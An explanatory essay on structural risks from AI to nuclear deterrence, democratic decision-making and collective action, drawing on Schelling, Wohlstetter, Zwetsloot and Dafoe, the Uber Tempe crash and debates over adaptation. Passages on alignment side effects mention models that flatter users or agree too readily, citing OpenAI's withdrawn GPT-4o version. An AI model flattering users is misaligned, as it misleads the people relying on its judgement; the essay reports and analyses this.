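# Structural risks from AI to nuclear stability, democracy and collective decision-making

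## The basics of deterrence, democratic decisions and collective action

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is danger that arises because the technology changes the incentives or environment of decision-makers, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. The idea applies to many fields, including cyber operations and labour markets, but the stakes are largest in nuclear deterrence, which helps prevent nuclear war, and democratic self-government, through which societies decide what to do about their other problems. Arguments about both draw on older ideas. Nuclear strategists worked out in the 1950s what makes an arsenal deter attack, political scientists in the 1960s described government as a system for processing information, and scholars of international relations have long studied why states that want peace arm against one another.

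### Misuse, accidents and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed the structural category in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because most analysts at the time divided AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk comes from people using AI to do harm, as when a fraudster clones a woman's voice and calls her parents for money. Accident risk comes from AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits another vehicle.

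Job applications offer an everyday example of structural risk. Applicants use AI to write their cover letters, the software does what they ask, and nobody lies. Employers then receive far more letters, all of them fluent, and can no longer tell which applicants made an effort. Some employers rely on personal contacts instead, and applicants without contacts lose out. Nobody has misused the software and it has not malfunctioned, so punishing someone or repairing it would not help. The division of AI risks into misuse and technical failure has lasted nonetheless, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) repeats the complaint that it leaves out structural risks.

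### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) distinguishes it from compellence, which means trying to make an adversary do something. Scholars generally consider compellence harder because the adversary must visibly give in. Either kind of threat works only if the target believes it. Nuclear-armed states have difficulty making threats against each other believable, since a government that carried out its threat might bring about its own country's destruction. Their most believable threat is to retaliate for a nuclear attack on their own territory.

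Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

To deter an attack, a country needs weapons that can survive it and reach their targets. At the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disagreed with the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that attacking the United States would be folly even if Russia had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could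 withstand anything short of a hit that put them inside the crater, the chance of one surviving the attack would be about one in a million.

What deters, on this account, is second-strike capability: the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It has to

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms,
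- survive the enemy's attack,
- receive a decision to retaliate,
- reach enemy territory,
- get through the enemy's air defences, and
- destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

An attacker needs to stop the force at only one of these hurdles. The third is why strategists worry about more than the weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn leaders of attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces, and an arsenal that survives an attack is useless if no order reaches it. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, Dead Hand, in case this happened. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, if the sensors registered a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and the link to the leadership was down, launch authority passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

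States also protect themselves by keeping different kinds of nuclear forces, so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. The United States has three, known as its "triad". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it deploys 400 land-based intercontinental missiles in silos, operates 14 ballistic missile submarines, and has 20 B-2 and 74 B-52H bombers, which also fly conventional missions. The Department of Defense's *U.S. Nuclear Triad* explains the reasons for keeping all three. Submarines are the most survivable because they are very hard to find in the open ocean. Land-based missiles are the quickest to respond, and are so spread out that destroying them would take a very large attack. Bombers are the most flexible, since a president can move them forward as a signal and call them back. Much of this reasoning came after the fact. According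 to the Congressional Research Service, the United States developed three kinds of delivery vehicle largely because each military service wanted a share of the arsenal.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Britain relies on submarines alone for nuclear deterrence, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. He said Americans would not tolerate such trucks on their roads.

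### Why vulnerable weapons make an early strike tempting

Suppose two states could each launch a surprise attack that destroyed much of the other's nuclear arsenal before it could be used. This is called a counterforce strike. Neither state wants war, but each would rather strike first than be struck. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published 1960) compared this situation to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

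Schelling turned the story into a small model. Give peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack a value of *h*, being its victim −*h*, and simultaneous attack 0. Let *P* be the chance that the other side attacks for reasons outside the calculation, such as error or irrationality. In simplified form, waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and striking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so that waiting is the better choice only while

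*P* < 1 − *h*.

If *h* is 0.5, a state should strike only if the chance that its rival will attack is more than even, but if *h* is 0.9, a chance of just over one in ten is enough to make striking the better choice. Vulnerable weapons raise *h*, because a surprise attack then benefits the attacker more and harms the victim more. Both sides still prefer peace to any other outcome, and the same calculation applies to a purely defensive state. Once one side crosses the threshold, its rival can see this and attacks too.

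Schelling had expected each side's suspicion to raise the other's in a spiral of fear. He found no such spiral between calculating players who know each other's *P*. Either the threshold is crossed and both attack, or the suspicions make no difference. The spiral did appear when he let the players act from nervousness, and he argued that an imperfect warning system could produce it even between calm players. He also concluded that a state may gain by visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its enemy's alarm system.

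A frightened government has options short of an all-out first strike. It could adopt launch on warning, a policy of retaliating on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead has landed. This saves the weapons from destruction but leaves only minutes to detect a false alarm. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) thinks a limited nuclear strike, meant to scare the opponent into backing down, is much more likely than a full one, because only Russia comes close to having the forces for a full strike against the United States. He concedes that critics have a point when they say wars begin in political disputes and not in the technical features of missiles, but he answers that vulnerability matters once a dispute has become severe, whatever started it.

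### Narrow and broad senses of strategic stability

People usually call the absence of this temptation strategic stability, but they use the term loosely. Acton reports three senses, which he takes from the American arms control negotiator Edward Warner. In the narrowest sense, states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up their nuclear forces (arms race stability). In a broader sense, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and in the broadest, a world or region in which states live in peace and harmony.

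In its narrow sense, strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. This sense is better established in arms control. Arbatov (2022) quotes a joint American and Soviet statement of June 1990 that defined stability as "removing incentives for a nuclear first strike". It is also more useful for judging a new technology, because two states can stay at peace for years while their weapons grow more vulnerable, and someone who equated stability with peace would not notice the change until a crisis came.

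Acton treats arms races and crises as responses, on different timescales, to the same fear that an adversary might strike first. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases within days and dispersed aircraft from them. In early 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. This seems to have been part of his reason for sending missiles to Cuba.

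### Collective decisions as a loop

Democracies are vulnerable in a different way. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, focuses on collective self-determination, a society's capacity to form shared judgements and act on them through institutions that answer to it. The paper adapts an old political science model that treats government as a loop, which can break at each stage. Citizens send in demands and information, institutions turn them into decisions, and citizens respond to the results with new demands.

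| Stage | What happens when it works | How AI could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Citizens vote, comment on proposed rules, sue, protest and petition | Machine-written submissions swamp the channel, or no longer indicate how much citizens care |
| Processing | Legislatures, courts and agencies weigh what they receive and decide | Decisions move into systems that officials cannot inspect or that a supplier controls |
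| Feedback | Institutions publish decisions and reasons that citizens can understand and challenge | Citizens cannot find out how a decision came about, and so cannot contest it |

One of the draft's examples shows how this can happen without misuse or malfunction. An agency invites comments on a proposed rule and verifies that each one comes from a real person. Its officials have always treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows or cares a good deal about the matter. When most people write with AI, most letters are long and well argued. If the officials keep reading them the same way, they misjudge what the public wants, even though every submission is legitimate.

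AI can also harm democratic decisions before anyone writes to an agency, if it weakens people's own judgement. Epistemic risk is the risk that people become less able, individually and collectively, to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest two ways AI might create it: many people relying on a few similar models may come to frame issues alike, and an assistant that adapts to its user may reinforce what the user already thinks.

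The loop is an acknowledged simplification, and real institutions often carry out several of its steps at once. It did not run smoothly before AI either, since organised and wealthy groups have always had more success in getting heard. If AI makes writing and coordination easier, it could help other citizens catch up, or make new kinds of institution possible.

### Acting alone and acting together

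Whether states and societies can deal with such dangers separately depends partly on two patterns that are not specific to AI. One is the collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted together, but each has reason not to act alone. With climate change, for example, every country might be better off if all cut their emissions, but a country that cuts alone bears the full cost and gets only a small share of the benefit, so each waits for the others.

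AI companies can be in a similar position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that delays a model for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) mentions legal liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome of this competition.

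A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to feel safer make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with domestic life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. Germany built a powerful fleet, and the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, then pointed out that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring the British any closer to Berlin.

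Under such pressure, planners may overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British memorandum on rival railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

How severe the dilemma is depends on what a state would lose by holding back while its rival did not. Americans argued over this when they debated a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the country had enough of a margin to survive a Russian lead, while advocates thought a Russian lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. People who think about AI disagree in a similar way about how much harm falling behind would do, and they hold three main views. One, represented by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, is that the incentives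 themselves are the danger and rivals have to change them together. Others expect deterrence and democracies to adapt, because states will find countermeasures that keep their weapons safe and institutions will learn to use and withstand the new tools. A third view is that a country cannot count on its rivals to keep an agreement, and is safer staying ahead of them than coordinating with them.

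## The case that AI endangers societies by changing incentives

When a technology does harm, people usually look first for who misused it or what broke. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that this identifies only the last step in a chain of causes and favours remedies aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for offenders. Earlier steps often offer more chances to intervene. They argue that AI changes people's incentives, which in turn affect how people build and use AI.

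### How technology changes incentives: the railways of 1914

Before the First World War, European armies planned to mobilise by rail on interlocking schedules, so governments had to decide quickly and could not easily mobilise only part of their forces. In *War by train timetable*, the historian Paul Ham describes a race to deliver the most men, arms and supplies to the front, in which one country would provoke its enemy to send trains by sending its own. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. Even so, a government that wanted only to defend itself had a reason to move early, much like Schelling's householder with the gun.

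Historians dispute how much this mattered. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that the timetables "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen, but Ham notes that the trains could have been stopped, though with difficulty. A contributor to a forum of the scholarly network H-Diplo/ISSF (2017) called "war by timetable" a vexed question, and the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online reports that historians also disagree about the war plans themselves, especially Germany's and Britain's. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge the debate, but their argument requires only that the timetables made waiting riskier, which would have made war more likely even though ministers could still have chosen to wait.

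Their main example for AI concerns nuclear weapons. Better data processing might let a state find and destroy missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe. A rival that feared this would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war might involve no AI at all. In 2019 they thought it was not yet clear how plausible this was. They saw similar pressures in cyber operations, where stronger offensive tools could push states to break into each other's networks pre-emptively, and in markets, where AI that favours large firms could lead to monopoly. They suggest spotting such cases early by asking whether a technology makes defensive moves harder to tell from offensive ones, whether it spreads easily, and whether it makes a competition look winner-take-all.

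### How incentives change technology: the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Eleven months later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit. On this account, more or better engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained.

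The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, later gave a more complicated account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed, so it never correctly predicted her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake at full strength if that would only soften a crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency brake to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this brake might have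 prevented the crash or made it less severe. The vision system had failed after all, and Uber had technical reasons for both braking decisions.

The account of career pressure comes from Business Insider, which in 2018 interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal emails. In one email, a member of the product team set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres, saying that sudden braking or swerving could endanger other drivers. The timing suggests that they may have acted to please their superiors, but does not establish it. The incentive is clearer in Uber's decision to put one operator in each car instead of two, which allowed the company to log more miles without hiring more people. The lone operator in Tempe was streaming a television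 show on her phone. Uber acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Its chair, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). Only the operator was held criminally responsible. A prosecutor found that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*), and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

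One crash cannot show that competition generally makes developers less careful, but there is some broader evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, because these fall largely on other people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people, many of them from South Africa or Poland, chose between safe and unsafe development, and reports that falling behind pushed players toward the unsafe option. Players in a game have much less at stake than the head of an AI company, so the experiment supports the idea that competition can make people less careful but does not show how strong the effect is in the industry.

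### The counterfactual test

Someone who sees a harm as misuse imagines preventing it by changing a malicious person's motives or denying them access to the technology, while someone who sees it as an accident imagines a more careful or competent engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose testing for structural danger by asking whether the level of risk would stay roughly the same if any single agent behaved better. They compare such a danger to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

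Google DeepMind researchers, including Dafoe, later turned the test into a definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and that would still have happened if any one person's behaviour, or any one system's alignment or safety controls, had been different. Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend.

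The Tempe crash fails this test if one considers only that night, because the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. But the NTSB also called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A different operator might therefore have had a similar crash on another night. The result depends on whether the test is applied to a single death or to the risk of running a fleet of cars this way.

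It also depends on who counts as an agent. If Uber counts as one, a single agent could have removed much of the danger. After the crash, Uber did make Volvo's emergency brake available during testing and bring back the second operator. The case is good evidence that incentives inside a company can make its products less safe, but weaker evidence that companies need to act together.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe nonetheless conclude that when a situation pushes everyone towards risky choices, the most effective remedy, and sometimes the only one, is to change people's behaviour in a coordinated way. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose the same rules on all competitors. The NTSB recommended this after Tempe, when it urged federal regulators to require a safety assessment from every company testing such cars on public roads. Between countries, no authority has that power. Zwetsloot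 and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. An agreement to prevent this would need

- a shared definition of the problem,
- consensus on where to draw the lines,
- technical means of monitoring them, and
- the political means to punish violations credibly.

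They concede that even this might not be enough. The precedents they cite are the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

The argument has a gap because the counterfactual test can show that good conduct by one party is not enough to remove a danger, but not that the remedy must be joint. That party may still be able to remove the danger by changing the situation. For example, a state with vulnerable bombers can build better shelters without anyone's agreement. Whether a joint remedy is needed may depend on whether the danger involves nuclear weapons, AI companies or public institutions.

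### Democratic harms from well-aligned models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues extend this reasoning to democracy, though they use the term "sociopolitical risks". They consider which dangers would remain if the model were better aligned, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagine a better-behaved person.

Some risks would remain even if AI models were perfectly aligned, because they come from AI's low cost and the scale at which it can be used. For example, aligned models would still make it cheap to overwhelm an agency with public comments. Alignment also doesn't stop employers and governments from replacing human workers, and citizens may lose influence over institutions that no longer need their labour.

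Alignment itself causes other risks. The training that makes models safe and helpful can also narrow the range of ideas they express, or lead them to agree too readily with their users. It can also carry a developer's values into public administration, because a government that buys a model gets the rules its developer wrote for it. If the government's values differ, problems arise because the model follows those rules exactly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think alignment research can only partly reduce such side effects because, for instance, making output more varied may make it less consistent and less safe. They are more hopeful about the remaining problems, which come from the limits of current models, such as explanations that do not reflect how a model reached its answer.

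Other papers reach similar conclusions through different arguments. *Misalignment or misuse?* gives another example of a side effect. It argues that some influential alignment techniques, if they work, probably raise the chance of catastrophic misuse, though it calls this speculative. A system that readily follows new instructions may also follow them from the wrong person. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that severe societal risks may remain even if a system is perfectly aligned to a fixed target at one level of organisation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), on the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in economies, cultures and states, finds that this could happen without any scheming by AI systems. Companies resist regulation to protect future profits, states compete for economic and strategic advantage, and individuals adopt what benefits them.

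The argument that AI can pose risks even when it is aligned is logically strong. If a harm comes from the volume of acceptable text, making each text more acceptable will not prevent it. How large the harm is remains an open question, and a single institution may still be able to remedy it. For example, an agency could replace open comments with a randomly selected panel of citizens, one of the safeguards that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues discuss.

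Risks caused by alignment depend more on developers' choices. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider this a partial remedy. They say the training incentives behind the behaviour persist, since developers still reward models for seeming helpful. If users prefer agreeable assistants, a company that reduces flattery much further may lose some of them to a competitor.

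### Is "structural" a useful category?

The Uber crash involved a distracted operator, immature software and pressure to show progress. Most harms have mixed causes like these, which is the main objection to treating structural risk as a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, responds that "structural" is primarily a perspective, which one can also take on accidents and misuse. On this reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would reduce it.

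The post's writer later became more sceptical of the idea of structural risk, and wrote in a comment that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all at once. A risk could be called structural if it were "mostly" a matter of incentives, but the writer thought it unclear what "mostly" means and had come to find the extra abstraction unnecessary and confusing.

Shah and colleagues likewise say that their four risk areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) overlap and are not a categorisation, but they still use them to divide up the work. Their paper leaves structural risks out of its scope because these often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. That is reasonable for a technical paper, but it shows that the label has practical consequences. If a company cuts testing short to keep up with a rival, its engineers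 may take responsibility for the faulty model but regard the race as someone else's problem.

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) raises a different objection to the usual labels in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks "accident" makes a harm sound unforeseeable and "misuse" suggests a villain. Neither word fits people who knowingly accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit, and using only these two labels hides negligence. Lawyers use a finer scale, which runs from intent through oblique intent (harm is a known side effect), recklessness (harm is a known risk) and negligence (harm is a risk the person should have known about) to true accident.

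Several readers disagreed. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents, and that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought the word "structural" was more likely to excuse people, since it suggests that no person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them towards less caution.

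Shah's worry applies to some uses of the term. A post by Justin on the Effective Altruism Forum defines structural risks as those for which no individual actor or action can be specifically blamed. The Uber case shows why this is a poor criterion, since it involved both bad incentives and people to blame. An account of incentives helps mainly with making another death less likely, rather than with deciding who should answer for the first.

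The concept of structural risk therefore does not work well for sorting events. Krueger's own estimate that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural has no clear meaning without a rule for sorting mixed cases. But the concept describes a real possibility that the older labels miss. Byrnes, who defends the word "accident", gives an example in which two countries at war each use an AI system that does what its generals want, and between them the systems kill everyone. Neither system has malfunctioned, and neither country has to be a bad actor. The counterfactual test is also still useful if one specifies the danger, the agents and the period, and treats the answer as a matter of degree.

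## The case that deterrence and democracies will adapt

The counterfactual test leaves out how people in danger would protect themselves. Some writers who accept that AI changes incentives think these responses matter more than who caused the danger. A state whose missiles become easier to find has a strong reason to hide them better. New technologies have usually taken years to spread, which gave legislatures and courts time to respond. On this view, societies can handle most structural risks through many separate adjustments, without a grand agreement among rivals.

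### Why nuclear disputes turn on resolve

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the case that nuclear deterrence will adapt in *Foreign Affairs* and then on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They start from an idea they credit to Schelling and Jervis, that between nuclear-armed states the balance of resolve matters more than the balance of power. The side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war, usually because it cares more about the outcome, gets its way.

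Schelling explained how nuclear rivals can put pressure on each other even when neither would start a nuclear war on purpose. Even in a minor border dispute, a government can move troops or raise its alert level, which makes it more likely that the crisis will escalate beyond either side's control. The rivals then compete over how much of this shared danger they will tolerate.

A simple calculation illustrates why power matters less than one might expect. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth *V* to a state, giving in is worth 0, and a nuclear war would cost it *C*. Standing firm against a risk of war *r* makes sense only while (1 − *r*)*V* is greater than *rC*, which means

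*r* < *V* / (*V* + *C*).

If a state would lose 1,000 in a war over an issue worth 10 to it, it should accept a risk of war of up to about 1%. A rival that values the same issue at 100 should accept about 9%, so the first state has to back down sooner. Neither side's wealth appears in the formula, so AI that only made a country richer would not help it much in such a dispute. But AI that let it destroy its rival's weapons before they could be used would lower *C*, its loss from war, and it could then threaten a much higher risk of war.

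Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage has let Washington dictate to these governments on matters they consider vital. These cases are good evidence that wealth alone does not overcome a nuclear deterrent. They are weaker evidence about AI that threatens the deterrent itself, because Russia and North Korea could still strike back.

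Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect most states to keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike, because an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, with no chance to rehearse. The defender has the much easier task of keeping the attacker unsure of success, and can often do so with cheap measures that don't require advanced AI, such as decoys or netting over roads. AI may even help the defender to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

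Experts and governments disagree about how much doubt about a first strike's success is enough to deter it. Many academics think that an attack which destroyed 90% of an arsenal would still be pointless, because the remaining 10% would devastate the attacker. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, a view known as damage limitation. If they are right, AI could change what a state dares to threaten well before it makes a perfect first strike possible.

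If deterrence survives, there is less to gain from racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An essay in Lawfare argues that AGI will either leave deterrence intact, in which case the winner of the race will not rule the world, or undermine it, which would endanger everyone, whoever wins.

Winter-Levy admits that adaptation also has drawbacks. States that fear for their arsenals build more warheads, and their rivals grow more hostile. Some protective measures make accidents more likely, such as letting lower-ranking officers launch weapons in case an attack cuts them off from their leaders. States could keep their second-strike capability while the chance of an unintended war rises, the kind of danger Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind.

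### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about civilian life in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people remained in control. In a later guide on their newsletter of the same name, they stressed that the term doesn't imply AI's effects will be small or easy to foresee.

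Their argument depends on distinguishing invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people tend to confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns these into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often after organisations, habits and laws have changed. Invention can be very fast while diffusion remains slow.

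Their main precedent is electricity, which hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. AI seemed to be following a similar path in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

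Errors slow the spread of AI further where they can do serious harm. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep hospitals, courts and regulators cautious.

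Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the worry that competition makes companies careless. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mining companies cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost. In self-driving cars, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, while Waymo, which had a stronger safety culture, took the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped to cause these results. But a car crash is easy to trace to a company, and they acknowledge that social media went differently, because researchers still disagree about what harm its algorithms do and regulators were slow to act.

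Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. A badly run reactor mainly endangers the country that built it, so each government had its own reason to demand safety. If AI accidents are also mostly local, a country can protect itself by regulating alone, and joint action is largely unnecessary. However, Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from this analysis, so their argument cannot support the claim that nuclear deterrence will adapt.

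### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can predict AI's harms well, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb shocks and keep working. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on openly released models. They expect such restrictions to become harsher over time and still fail, because the knowledge needed to build powerful models has already spread widely and training costs keep falling. Restrictions would also leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers, so those suppliers' weaknesses would affect everyone.

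The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, develops the argument with examples from computer security. When internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at installing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. The American government did try to restrict encryption, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. It later gave up most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

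Structural harms need attention even if societies are resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, the erosion of trust and democratic backsliding deserve more attention than catastrophes caused by AI escaping human control. They share many of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' fears, and disagree mainly about how much time there is to respond and how to use it. Building resilience, for example through a free press and fair labour markets, would help a society through many kinds of shock.

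Adaptation needs funding, and this is the weak point of the case. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, that the American government is not known for any of these, and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. They warn that if it does not improve, it may impose the drastic restrictions they oppose. Institutions have adapted to past technologies, but often only after considerable harm that earlier action could have prevented.

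### Demand for misinformation

In 2023 many people expected generative AI to flood elections with convincing falsehoods. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier disagreed in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), arguing that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet most people saw few of them. A small minority consumed most of the misinformation, largely because they distrusted mainstream news or held strong political views, not because they couldn't find better information.

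They also argued that more realistic fakes would add little, since a real photograph with a false caption already works well enough. Messages tailored to each reader would still have to get that reader's attention, they said, and studies of targeted political advertising had found only modest effects.

Some earlier evidence fits their account. Grinberg and colleagues studied Twitter during the 2016 American election and found that 1% of the users in their sample accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. If that pattern persists, ten times as much false content may mostly reach the same people.

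The argument works best for content that people choose to read. It applies less well to chatbots, because people who ask a chatbot a question want a true answer and may not notice a slanted one. It does not apply to public institutions that must accept whatever they receive, such as an agency that has invited comments on a proposed rule.

### AI as an aid to deliberation

Some advocates of adaptation also argue that AI could improve collective decisions. The best-known evidence comes from Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion.

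The system worked with small groups of people in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It went through the following steps:

1. Each member wrote down an opinion privately.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election among these predicted rankings picked a winner.
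4. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it in response.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The revised statements gave some weight to minority views instead of just repeating the majority's. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population.

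These effects are real but modest. A 56% preference is not far above an even split, and the mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The participants also had no power to decide anything, and lobbyists and parties would have much more reason to manipulate a process that made law. Whoever ran the model would have some influence over which compromises people saw.

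The political theorist Hélène Landemore offers a reason to want such tools anyway. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that large and varied groups of ordinary citizens can make better decisions than small groups of experts, because people who think differently notice different mistakes. She relies partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group made up of the best individual problem-solvers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the result follows mostly from the theorem's assumptions and has little bearing on real groups.

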